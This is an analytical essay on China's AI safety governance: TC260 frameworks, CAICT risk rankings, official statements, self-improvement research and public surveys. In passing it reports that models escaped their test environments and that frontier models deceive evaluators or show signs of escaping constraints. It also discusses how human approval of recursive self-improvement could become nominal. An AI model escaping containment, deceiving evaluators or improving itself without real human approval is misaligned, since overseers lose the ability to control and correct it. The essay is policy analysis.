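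Treating these dangers as risks also lets regulators adjust their measures to the danger. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written by the European standards bodies' expert in China, version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". Regulators would grade a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The grades could set a limit if nobody were allowed to build or use a system in the top grade. Without such a rule, a higher grade means more precautions.

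### Innovation as the first priority

In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting the innovation and development of AI the "first priority". In the same sentence, it calls preventing and defusing safety risks the starting point and the end goal, and says development and safety deserve equal weight. Version 1.0 has nearly the same three phrases. The sentence could support almost any policy, and TC260 does not explain which aim should give way when a laboratory cannot achieve both.

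Wen denies that innovation and safety conflict. In the English excerpts of his interview published by China Daily, he rejects a fixed balance between them and says the level of safety measures should depend on the risks that appear as innovation proceeds. He adds that innovation without safety could become a destructive force. Sheehan and Singer think China in practice gives more weight to the opportunities than to the risks, but that the growing technical detail may be giving substance to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic.

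The drafters also understand safety more broadly than most Western writers on AI risk do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the list of inherent risks in version 3.0 includes the danger that "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The same chapter covers models that deceive their evaluators. A programme to make more chips in China would therefore count as reducing AI risk, even though it would also make superintelligence easier to build.

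### How guidance becomes a duty

None of the three versions is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" and notes that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI. Wen told CCTV that regulators can still use the framework as a ruler to measure companies. According to CAICT, companies must complete a safety assessment and register a generative AI service before launching it. Officials judging whether a company's precautions are adequate will naturally look at what TC260 recommends.

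Guidance can also become standards quickly, as it did for the labelling of AI-generated content. In September 2024, TC260 recommended standards and regulations for visible and hidden labels. In January 2025, it published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework. By October 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer, some of the labelling standards were final and in force. They expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 was inviting organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

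Sheehan and Singer point out that control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. Regulators who want to trace such content have good reason to require labels. The Party also has an interest in keeping AI under human control, because an AI outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. But labelling is a small burden, while a limit on self-improvement could make China lose its place at the frontier.

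Regulation of AI agents is at an earlier stage of the same process. TC260's work plan for 2026 listed agent safety as one of six priorities for AI safety standards. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular early that year, prompted a series of warnings from Chinese cybersecurity authorities. In May 2026 the government issued guidelines on AI agents. Such guidelines set out what the authorities want from companies but are not binding on their own. A regulator could enforce the same demands by writing them into measures that carry penalties, making a technical standard compulsory, or refusing to register a service that falls short.

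AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them for the next one to two years. They would cover security testing, connections between agents, groups of agents working together and the classification of applications by risk. The newsletter predicts that a basic security framework will appear first and describes a shift from occasional warnings to a more systematic approach. A company deploying agents in 2028 may therefore face obligations that began as recommendations. Most would concern how securely it runs its agents, not how capable they may become.

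A statute could go further. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular AI technologies that pose extreme risks. He cites warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and wants strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power. According to a summary of his essay in AI Safety in China, he sees this as a step to follow a comprehensive AI law. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans have been vaguer, and Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether it is needed. Of the proposals described here, his is the closest to a legal means of stopping a superintelligence project. The State Council would decide whether to stop a project and, presumably, whether to resume it.

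### Who wrote the frameworks

TC260 states in the preface to version 3.0 that it organised specialist bodies, research institutes and companies to draft the framework under the CAC's guidance. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice from the official news agency Xinhua, names two of them, the CAC's own data and technology centre and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute under the CAC. According to the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, also under the CAC, organised the drafting of that version.

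Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 also include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. They describe a coalition of regulators, academics and businesses, and mention no consumer associations, trade unions or ordinary citizens.

Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, writes that "the Chinese government" drafted version 2.0 of the framework with professional institutions and leading enterprises. Because the regulator supervised the text and the state press presented it as the government's work, a foreign government can treat the framework as better evidence of the official view than any number of scientists' signatures.

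Sheehan and Singer also conclude that TC260 writes mainly for a domestic audience. It released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before China presented a different AI initiative at the United Nations, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards. They reached this conclusion despite the official English translations and the references to China's diplomatic initiatives, which suggest that TC260 might be writing mainly to impress foreigners. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the warnings about loss of control are less likely to be for show.

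A ban on superintelligence would need the cooperation of companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so involving them in the drafting may help secure compliance. However, the guidance they helped write makes innovation the first priority, and their willingness to accept a ban remains untested.

Experts outside this circle may have less influence. Geopolitechs writes that Chinese academics argue intensely about AI governance, but that many of their discussions seem to have little effect on policy. Scholars who want to influence the framework probably do better by contributing to it than by criticizing it publicly, which gives them a reason to propose measures the CAC can accept.

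### The role of the public

Version 1.0 gives ordinary people three roles. They should learn about AI risks through the education and publicity that TC260 recommends. They should use AI products carefully by reading the terms of service, protecting their personal information and avoiding excessive use. They should also be able to make complaints and reports about AI risks, through a mechanism that TC260 recommends to form "an effective social supervision atmosphere".

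Social supervision is a common phrase in Chinese official writing for scrutiny by citizens, the press and social organisations. Version 3.0 again includes it alongside government regulation and industry self-regulation. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on how version 3.0 divides responsibilities, lists social supervision, but nobody interviewed explained how it would work. An official from the CAC's data centre talked about gaps in testing, a researcher from the cyberspace academy described how companies, outside evaluators and regulators would check one another's work, and an industry representative explained how trade bodies could share information about incidents.

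A complaints mechanism is useful for harm that people can see. If a chatbot reveals someone's telephone number, that person can report it, and a regulator can learn from many similar reports. Nobody outside a laboratory could use the mechanism against an unreleased superintelligent system, because there would be no product to complain about, and after its release a complaint might come too late.

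Version 1.0 also says that developers should listen to public opinion, but lists this as one of several possible measures, along with internal discussions and expert evaluation. The English text mentions consent twice, once to warn against collecting personal data without it and once in reference to the consent forms that service providers give to users. The drafters therefore recognise that a company needs a person's permission to use their data, but they do not address whether anyone needs the public's permission to build the system.

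### Public comment on the frameworks and on binding rules

TC260 does not appear to have opened any of the three versions for public comment. The official announcements of versions 2.0 and 3.0 describe drafting by invited institutions and mention no consultation. Version 1.0 invites "all stakeholders to refine the governance framework" but does not explain how. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary. NIST did publish drafts of its framework for public comment.

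China does consult the public on binding AI rules. The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments by email or post until 10 May. The final version, which took effect on 15 August, was considerably milder. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data were truthful and accurate, and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version only required them to take effective measures to improve the quality of the data, and it dropped the three-month deadline.

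The draft changed substantially after the comment period, which suggests that the comments had some effect. Most of the changes helped companies, which had lawyers to write detailed submissions and had warned that the draft was unworkable. Without a published record of the comments, it is hard to tell whether ordinary users had any influence. The CAC also added an exemption for organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures would not apply to a laboratory that built a superintelligent system for internal use. The final rule therefore does not cover the most dangerous projects, although the consultation is sometimes held up as a model of openness in Chinese AI policy.

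Later consultations have also concerned products and professional conduct. CAICT lists draft measures on AI ethics from August 2025 and on AI that imitates human personality, which it dates to January 2026. Users could therefore object to the second set before it led ByteDance and Alibaba to announce that they would end their customised agents, but they had no comparable chance to object to the sentence that makes innovation the first priority or to ask for a ban instead of vigilance.

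TC260 is a technical committee that revises a long catalogue of risks every year, so it has good reason to consult engineers. Most members of the public would have little to say about poisoned training data. But the framework also contains judgements that are not technical, such as how to weigh faster development against a danger to human survival, and an engineer at Huawei has no better claim to make those than one of the company's customers.

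### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework. Its researchers ranked risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, they gave high priority to severe and likely risks found in current systems, and medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. They rated self-aware AI and loss of control over artificial general intelligence "medium-low priority". They thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, and that the technology was immature. They still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

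The ranking is defensible as a plan for this year's work. Regulators can act on leaking chatbots today, and CAICT had evidence of other immediate dangers. When it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk.

The ranking is much weaker as a judgement about the size of the danger, because a very severe risk can be unlikely and still deserve the most attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data leak is certain to happen this year and will harm 100,000 people, and that there is a one in 10,000 chance that an AI system will escape control and harm all 1.4 billion people in China. The expected number of people harmed is 100,000 for the leak and 140,000 for the escape, and the escape would harm each person far more. The immaturity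 of the technology is also a doubtful reason for delay, because safeguards against an irreversible failure are useful only if they are ready before the technology is.

CAICT's estimate of the likelihood also soon looked outdated. Ten months later, TC260's drafters wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and TC260 to the system that the CAC oversees, so the difference may partly reflect their separate duties.

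The ranking also shows that foreign observers can be wrong to treat scientists' signatures as a sign of their institution's priorities. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai demand for global red lines in July 2025, both work at CAICT. Four months later, CAICT put loss of control near the bottom of its list. The two may have disagreed with the ranking, or they may have accepted it but thought that a distant danger still needs red lines now.

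In its January 2026 report, CAICT mentions the Shanghai statement and its call for red lines on AI behaviour. It also devotes one sentence to the Statement on Superintelligence, describing it as a warning from scientists that a technological turning point would bring enormous potential risks as well as a breakthrough. That sentence leaves out the proposed prohibition and the requirement that the public agree before anyone lifts the ban.

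## What Chinese leaders and AI companies have said and done about the limits

Calling for limits on AI is easy until somebody has to give something up. The Chinese government could show that such calls bind it by holding back a model it wanted, letting foreign inspectors into a data centre or refusing permission for a project. A company could leave out an ability that customers would pay for. The public record up to early December 2026 contains little evidence of such sacrifices. Chinese leaders and Party writers describe the danger in stronger terms than they used to, but they have announced no limit on how capable a Chinese system may become. One company has given up a little capability, while others are openly working towards AI that improves itself.

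### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference on 17 July that laws, monitoring and emergency systems should keep AI "always under human control". He added that "we must" also "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, believes this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI (*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina collection of specialists' comments). At a closed Politburo study session in January, Xi had raised the same worry about future technologies in general.

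These phrases take up little of the speech. The first of Xi's four points was innovation, and the second was risk. On innovation, he said countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity", encourage open source and apply AI across industry. Right after mentioning human control, he objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept", the usual Chinese complaint about American export controls. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and offered 30 countries a weather-warning system. He did not mention superintelligence or tell any Chinese laboratory to hold back.

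It is also unclear what Xi wants to keep under control. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees one hint of a more technical worry in his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, because inherent risks would include a system behaving unpredictably on its own. But she thought an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI. A government could pursue that aim by, for example, teaching schoolchildren not to depend on chatbots.

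Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was more impressed. Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics, and Lu calls its new prominence a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She does not claim to know whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

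Official documents soon repeated Xi's wording, but not everyone who repeated his message stressed the same danger. Two days after the speech, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website repeated his comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The commentator mostly defined steadiness as avoiding biased algorithms, people seeing only one point of view online, and misuse of personal data, and did not mention losing control of an AI system. A provincial official who relied on the commentary for guidance would probably inspect recommendation algorithms rather than AI laboratories.

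### The quarrel over slowing down

The Straits Times reports that both American and Chinese models escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. In a July article on the *Qiushi* website, written after an American case of this kind, Zhong Yan accepted that loss of control was a real risk and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control. Zhong also blamed the American preference for letting the market lead and said European regulation was too strict for innovation. Zhong ruled out refusing to develop AI and instead proposed speeding up its governance.

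In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the most advanced AI work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. When a Reuters journalist asked China's foreign ministry for its view, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that everyone should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm global governance. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*, took this to mean that Beijing thought the whole alarm was nonsense.

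Guo's words, which Wilkins quotes, are less definite than that. He did not deny that AI could escape control, and he did not mention a slowdown. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that he was rejecting warnings aimed at China, and concludes that he may have been resisting the geopolitical framing. That reading fits Xi's speech better, since it would be odd for a spokesman to dismiss a danger that the president had described two months before. But Guo did not welcome a slowdown in principle or ask what the Americans would offer, though he could easily have done so.

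The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the People's Daily, went further and attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Yet the same newspaper had reported the American warnings neutrally on 10 September. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the article, which reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade but did not consider the threat imminent. The official newspaper therefore informed Chinese readers about the danger, but also encouraged them to distrust an American company that wanted to slow down because of it.

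That distrust has a reasonable basis. If both countries slowed by the same amount, the United States would keep its lead of some months, and the export controls that limit China's supply of chips would remain. An official who feared losing control of AI might still reject an offer on those terms. But the reply and the newspaper's attack are evidence against any claim that China has already endorsed a halt.

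### The "intelligence explosion" article

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published an article by an author writing as Qing Yuan, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The article said that in an "intelligence explosion" (self-improving AI becoming vastly more capable in a short time), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be major risks to human survival. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie analysis of the governance frameworks, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs.

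Some readers note that the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The rest of the sentence weakens this second doubt because, however *baofa* is translated, Qing Yuan connects it with goals that people did not intend and with a threat to human survival, which is the substance of the Western worry.

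The content was less new than its appearance in *Qiushi*. According to The Straits Times, the 2025 governance framework had already described a sudden leap in intelligence after which AI might seek power, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website had referred to threats to human survival. Party officials look to *Qiushi* for the correct line, so an idea that appears there has moved up from the specialists. Sheehan's judgement, which is about the outlet as much as the words, therefore seems right.

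Qing Yuan's recommendations are much milder. The warning is a single sentence in a long paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. The paragraph concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross but does not specify any, and in the same sentence asks for room for industry to experiment and for AI's full economic value to be realized. Because rivalry makes a broad agreement unlikely soon, Qing Yuan would begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

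Starting with easy subjects is a sensible way to build trust between governments that have little of it. It is also slow, and cooperation on flood warnings would do nothing about a danger that the author thinks may already be visible in current models. The article never suggests that China, or anyone else, should slow down.

### Guardrails with Washington

Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen three days after the article appeared. The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" on AI (jacquesthibs). China's own account of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so the main evidence for this promise is Trump's description. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, and he presented this as one of the trip's major achievements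 (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

This continues an understanding from November 2024, when Xi agreed with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Both agreements limit how armies use AI, not how capable it may become. A superintelligent system could arguably plan an entire war and still comply, provided a general gave the final approval.

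The vocabulary of these talks could also mislead campaigners. Trump now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A future US-Chinese text on "super intelligence" may therefore concern chatbots and factory robots, and campaigners would need to read it closely before counting it as support for a prohibition. In late September the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, where they could at least discuss the narrower meaning.

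China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). China's absence is only slight evidence of reluctance, because the United States did not sign either and China has usually preferred to negotiate through the United Nations. The text also set no common risk limits, so a Chinese signature would have shown little about China's willingness to accept them.

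### What companies have promised and given up

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, endorsed AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models for serious dangers, to be more open about what the models can do and to give staff clear responsibility for safety. Such promises can improve a company's habits and make it easier for a regulator to ask later why a test never took place, but the companies largely judge for themselves whether they have kept these promises.

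Zhipu had made a stronger promise at the Seoul AI summit that May, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. If Zhipu abandoned a model its customers wanted in order to keep this promise, that would show the commitment was binding.

Moonshot has made a smaller sacrifice. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Customers pay for capable models, and skill at attacking software overlaps with skill at securing it, so the company gave up something of value. Its method resembles the official advice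 to keep sensitive data on weapons out of training.

The result also shows that this kind of restraint may achieve little. The previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so the new one was far better at hacking even after the removal. Moonshot then published the weights on 4 November, which allows anyone with enough computing power to train the missing material back in. The company slightly reduced a dangerous ability but applied no limit on how much of it a model may have before release. Under the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, the question would have been whether the model could carry out a seriously damaging attack on its own, whatever its score before the removal.

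### Self-improvement and the first red line

Chinese developers are open about their interest in recursive self-improvement. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic, which said in June that its Mythos model was edging closer to recursive self-improvement. Zhipu's plan for a "fully self-training" model is the clearest example. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", which suggests that at least some in the industry regard it as ordinary engineering.

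In September, 35 Chinese researchers published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They included people from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which all have links to the scientists' dialogues on red lines. According to The Rundown AI, the roadmap's five levels differ in how much of the improvement process people hand over to AI. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers by level, placing about three quarters at the first two and only 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at the fifth. Nobody has yet solved the problem of sustaining gains from one generation of models to the next. The researchers expect the fastest progress in coding, where tests show almost at once whether a change works.

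The first Beijing red line forbids any system that can improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Whether this rule forbids a system depends on the system's level in the roadmap.

| Level | What the AI system does | Whether this respects the red line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Yes |
| 2 | Finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them | Yes, if people approve the fixes and help to make them |
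| 3 and 4 | Decides what to learn next and how to adapt after release | Doubtful, since many changes may happen without anyone looking at them |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | Only on a generous reading of "approval" and "assistance" |

The researchers allow for human control even at level 5. People could still set the system's objectives, protect the tests that measure it, decide how much computing power it gets and veto the release of a new model. A defender of the roadmap could therefore argue that every improvement has human approval and assistance, because people granted and supplied the computing power.

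A veto on release is a weak form of approval, however. By the time anyone uses it, the system has already improved itself, and the new version may have been at work inside the laboratory for weeks. The Rundown AI makes a similar point, that an agent used only internally could shape later models before the public sees any of them. Approval in advance is better, but it takes more engineers as the work speeds up. If, to use invented numbers, a system proposes 200 changes a day and an engineer needs half an hour to understand each one, checking them takes 100 hours a day, or 13 engineers working eight-hour shifts. At 2,000 changes a day, the company would need 125. A company racing its competitors would be strongly tempted to let one signature cover a month of changes, and the signature would then show only that somebody had agreed to let the system continue.

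The rule can also be read more strictly, as a limit on ability. A level 5 system would be able to redesign its own training with or without its owners' permission, so human control would depend on external restrictions, such as limits on computing power. If "able" refers to the model alone, level 5 crosses the line by definition, but if it refers to the model together with those restrictions, a laboratory might comply for as long as they worked.

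Chinese companies have probably not broken the first red line merely by pursuing AI self-improvement, and most of the published research seems compatible with it. But the work is heading toward a conflict, because the signatories made human assistance a condition of any improvement, and researchers who want to build the last human-made AI are trying to make that assistance unnecessary.

American companies are pursuing the same goal, so the problem is not specific to China. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat the automation of AI research as a risk with a threshold in their safety policies, while the roadmap presents it as a milestone. OpenAI's policy is to halt development at its highest threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. But this compares company policies with a research paper, which would not normally include rules about when to stop,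 and a company would find it harder to follow a rule about halting than to write one.

### Whether China is willing to coordinate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes a much more hopeful view of the official record than these company plans would suggest. In a memo last updated in October 2026, MIRI argues that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Besides Xi's speech, it cites Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". That year the foreign ministry supported discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos against letting "this reckless competition among countries" continue, and offered to discuss robust rules under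 the United Nations.

The quotations from Xi match the official English text. The consistency is impressive, since several officials in different jobs made similar offers over three years, both before and after Chinese models approached the American ones. A government would not need to do that merely to avoid embarrassment at one conference.

However, MIRI's selection is more favourable to China than the full record. It leaves out Xi's complaint about national security, which comes straight after a passage it quotes, and Guo's reply about fear-mongering, from the month before the update. No official in the memo supports a prohibition on superintelligence, or even a pause. Zhang wanted people to be able to stop a system, which is different from agreeing not to build one. Willingness to "coordinate" could also mean wanting a Chinese-led organisation, shared technical standards and fewer export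 controls, all of which China would want even if AI posed no danger to human survival.

China has not slowed its AI development, but conduct during a race is poor evidence of what a government would do if the race could end. Suppose a government rates a halt by both countries at 10, racing while the other halts at 7, both racing at 4, and halting alone at 0. If it thinks there is a chance *p* that the other side will halt, it values halting at 10*p* and racing at 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Halting is the better choice only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. This government would therefore keep racing if it gave the other side a 30% chance of stopping, even though it would most like a joint halt.

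If the government instead rates winning the race alone at 12, and the other numbers stay the same, it will never halt voluntarily, however likely the other side is to stop. When the chance of the other side stopping is 30%, both governments continue, although the first would welcome a treaty and the second would try to cheat on it. The Americans have not offered a binding halt, so we cannot tell from China's continued development which kind of government it has.

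Easier steps would reveal more about whether China wants a joint halt. A government that wanted one would have reason to work out in advance how each side could check the other's data centres, to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, or to state what it would accept in return for stopping. China has shown some interest in talks but has made no public offer as specific as these. MIRI's evidence is good enough to justify asking China for terms, but not to conclude that China has already given its answer.

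### Regulators who answer to the leadership

A sceptic can grant that China's leaders are sincere and still doubt that a Chinese limit would last. The argument runs as follows:

1. A limit binds a government only if somebody can enforce it when the government wants to break it.
2. China's regulators, standards bodies and courts all answer to the Party leadership.
3. So nobody inside China could enforce a limit on AI against the leadership.
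4. A Chinese limit would therefore last only as long as the leadership wanted it to.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs. It can punish a company that ignores a rule, but it could hardly forbid a project that Xi had ordered. Outside scrutiny would not make up for this at present. Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and the authorities expect outside bodies and researchers to test open models. But according to The Straits Times, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies like those Anthropic advocates.

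The regulator's lack of independence may even be an advantage against private companies. A regulator with the leadership behind it does not have to fear years of litigation, and the companies most likely to build superintelligence in China are private businesses such as Zhipu and Moonshot. If the leadership wanted to stop them, it could probably do so faster than an American administration could stop OpenAI. The sceptic's argument applies when the leadership wants the system for itself or decides that waiting is too risky for the country.

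The first premise is the weak point, because other countries can also enforce a limit. The Soviet Union had no independent regulators either, yet it destroyed a whole class of missiles under a 1987 treaty with the United States that let American inspectors watch. It had also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. The chance of getting caught was a large part of the difference. Inspecting data centres might likewise do more to hold China to a limit on AI than reforming its regulators, although training a model is easier to conceal than a missile base.

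However, foreign inspectors would be protecting their own countries, so none would object on behalf of the Chinese public if Washington and Beijing agreed to lift the limit together. Inspections can replace independent regulators as a way of making a government keep its commitments, but they give citizens no say in what those commitments should be.

### The Party's interest in control

Perhaps the Chinese leadership needs no outside pressure to prevent an AI disaster. Politicians in democracies have a reason to prevent one because voters might punish them if it happened. The Party fears losing power in any form, including to a machine. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. On this view, the Party's self-interest replaces public pressure and is more reliable, since the Party worries about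 its survival all the time, not only before elections.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an essay on 13 September that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power and to political stability, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). Chen runs the country's main intelligence agency, so unlike a scientist speaking for himself at a conference with foreign guests, he has the power to act on his fears.

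His fears differ from those in the Statement on Superintelligence, however. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is people using AI to tear society apart. Chen also expressed concern about American models that might attack China's critical infrastructure. The natural responses to such fears are tighter censorship, better cyberdefence and stronger Chinese models, and the last of these would speed up the race. An official who cares intensely about control can therefore conclude that China needs superintelligence before the Americans get it.

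Chinese leaders must also learn that a system is dangerous before their self-interest can help. Public pressure elsewhere works partly because journalists, opposition politicians and dissatisfied employees gain by exposing problems. A Chinese laboratory director who reports that a favoured national project may be uncontrollable risks his career, and his superiors risk theirs by passing the report on. So even leaders who wanted to stop in time could learn of the danger too late.

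Even a perfectly informed leadership would share only part of the public's interest. Nobody in the Politburo wants a machine that disobeys everyone, so the Party may be as motivated as any electorate to prevent that. But a superintelligence that obeyed the Party completely could monitor every citizen, predict every protest and do the work of people whose cooperation the government now needs. Many Chinese citizens might refuse such a system if they could, while the Party's interest in control would give it a reason to build one.

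## What surveys show about the Chinese public and Chinese AI researchers

Many Chinese citizens might refuse a superintelligence that obeyed the Party, but that is a guess until somebody asks them. Surveys can provide some of the information about what people want that a referendum would. They can also help test whether scientists who have called for limits on AI, such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, have similar views to the people they might stand in for.

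It is possible to survey the Chinese public about politics. According to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, scholars have surveyed political attitudes in China continuously since the 1980s, even as controls have tightened under Xi. Some of the results are probably not what officials wanted. For instance, only a small majority supported military intervention over Taiwan.

### Enthusiasm for AI products

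Chinese respondents are unusually keen on the AI they already have. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Chinese respondents were wary too, but they gave some of the highest scores in the study for trust, acceptance, excitement and optimism, according to KPMG's release of the same title (2025). In China, 93% of employees used AI for work, compared with 58% worldwide.

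Optimism about AI is also growing in China. The polling firm Ipsos asks people in 30 countries whether the benefits of products and services that use AI outweigh the drawbacks. The share of Chinese respondents who agreed rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The share rose by ten points in France and twelve in Germany, so the trend is not unique to China.

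These surveys probably make the Chinese public look keener than it is. Online surveys in China typically reach people younger and better educated than the average internet user, as Nicholson and Huang (2022) found with their own sample in *Making the List*. The 93% figure suggests a similar problem. KPMG's China summary, *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), counts only employees who use AI intentionally, so it should exclude a delivery rider whose app plans routes with AI. China has enormous numbers of riders, cleaners and builders, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were deliberately using AI at work by January 2025. The researchers more likely reached office workers in cities.

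The larger problem is that none of these results concerns superintelligence, and a perfect sample would not have changed that. A nurse who likes using a chatbot to write up her notes has not agreed that anyone should build a machine that could do her whole job, or one that nobody could switch off.

### Zeng Yi's survey on strong AI

In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) asked Chinese respondents a question much closer to the subject of the Statement on Superintelligence. They defined "strong AI" as covering both human-level AI and superintelligence. They posted the questionnaire online from May to July 2021 and shared it through the messaging app WeChat, including in groups of friends. Of the 1,032 people who gave valid answers, 298 studied or developed AI, 337 worked in other academic fields, mostly natural science, and 397 had other professions.

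The respondents included 63 invited experts with honours from leading Chinese computing and AI organisations. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who signed the Beijing red lines three years later, helped with recruitment and early planning.

| View | All respondents | Experts with honours |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop strong AI | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
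| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |

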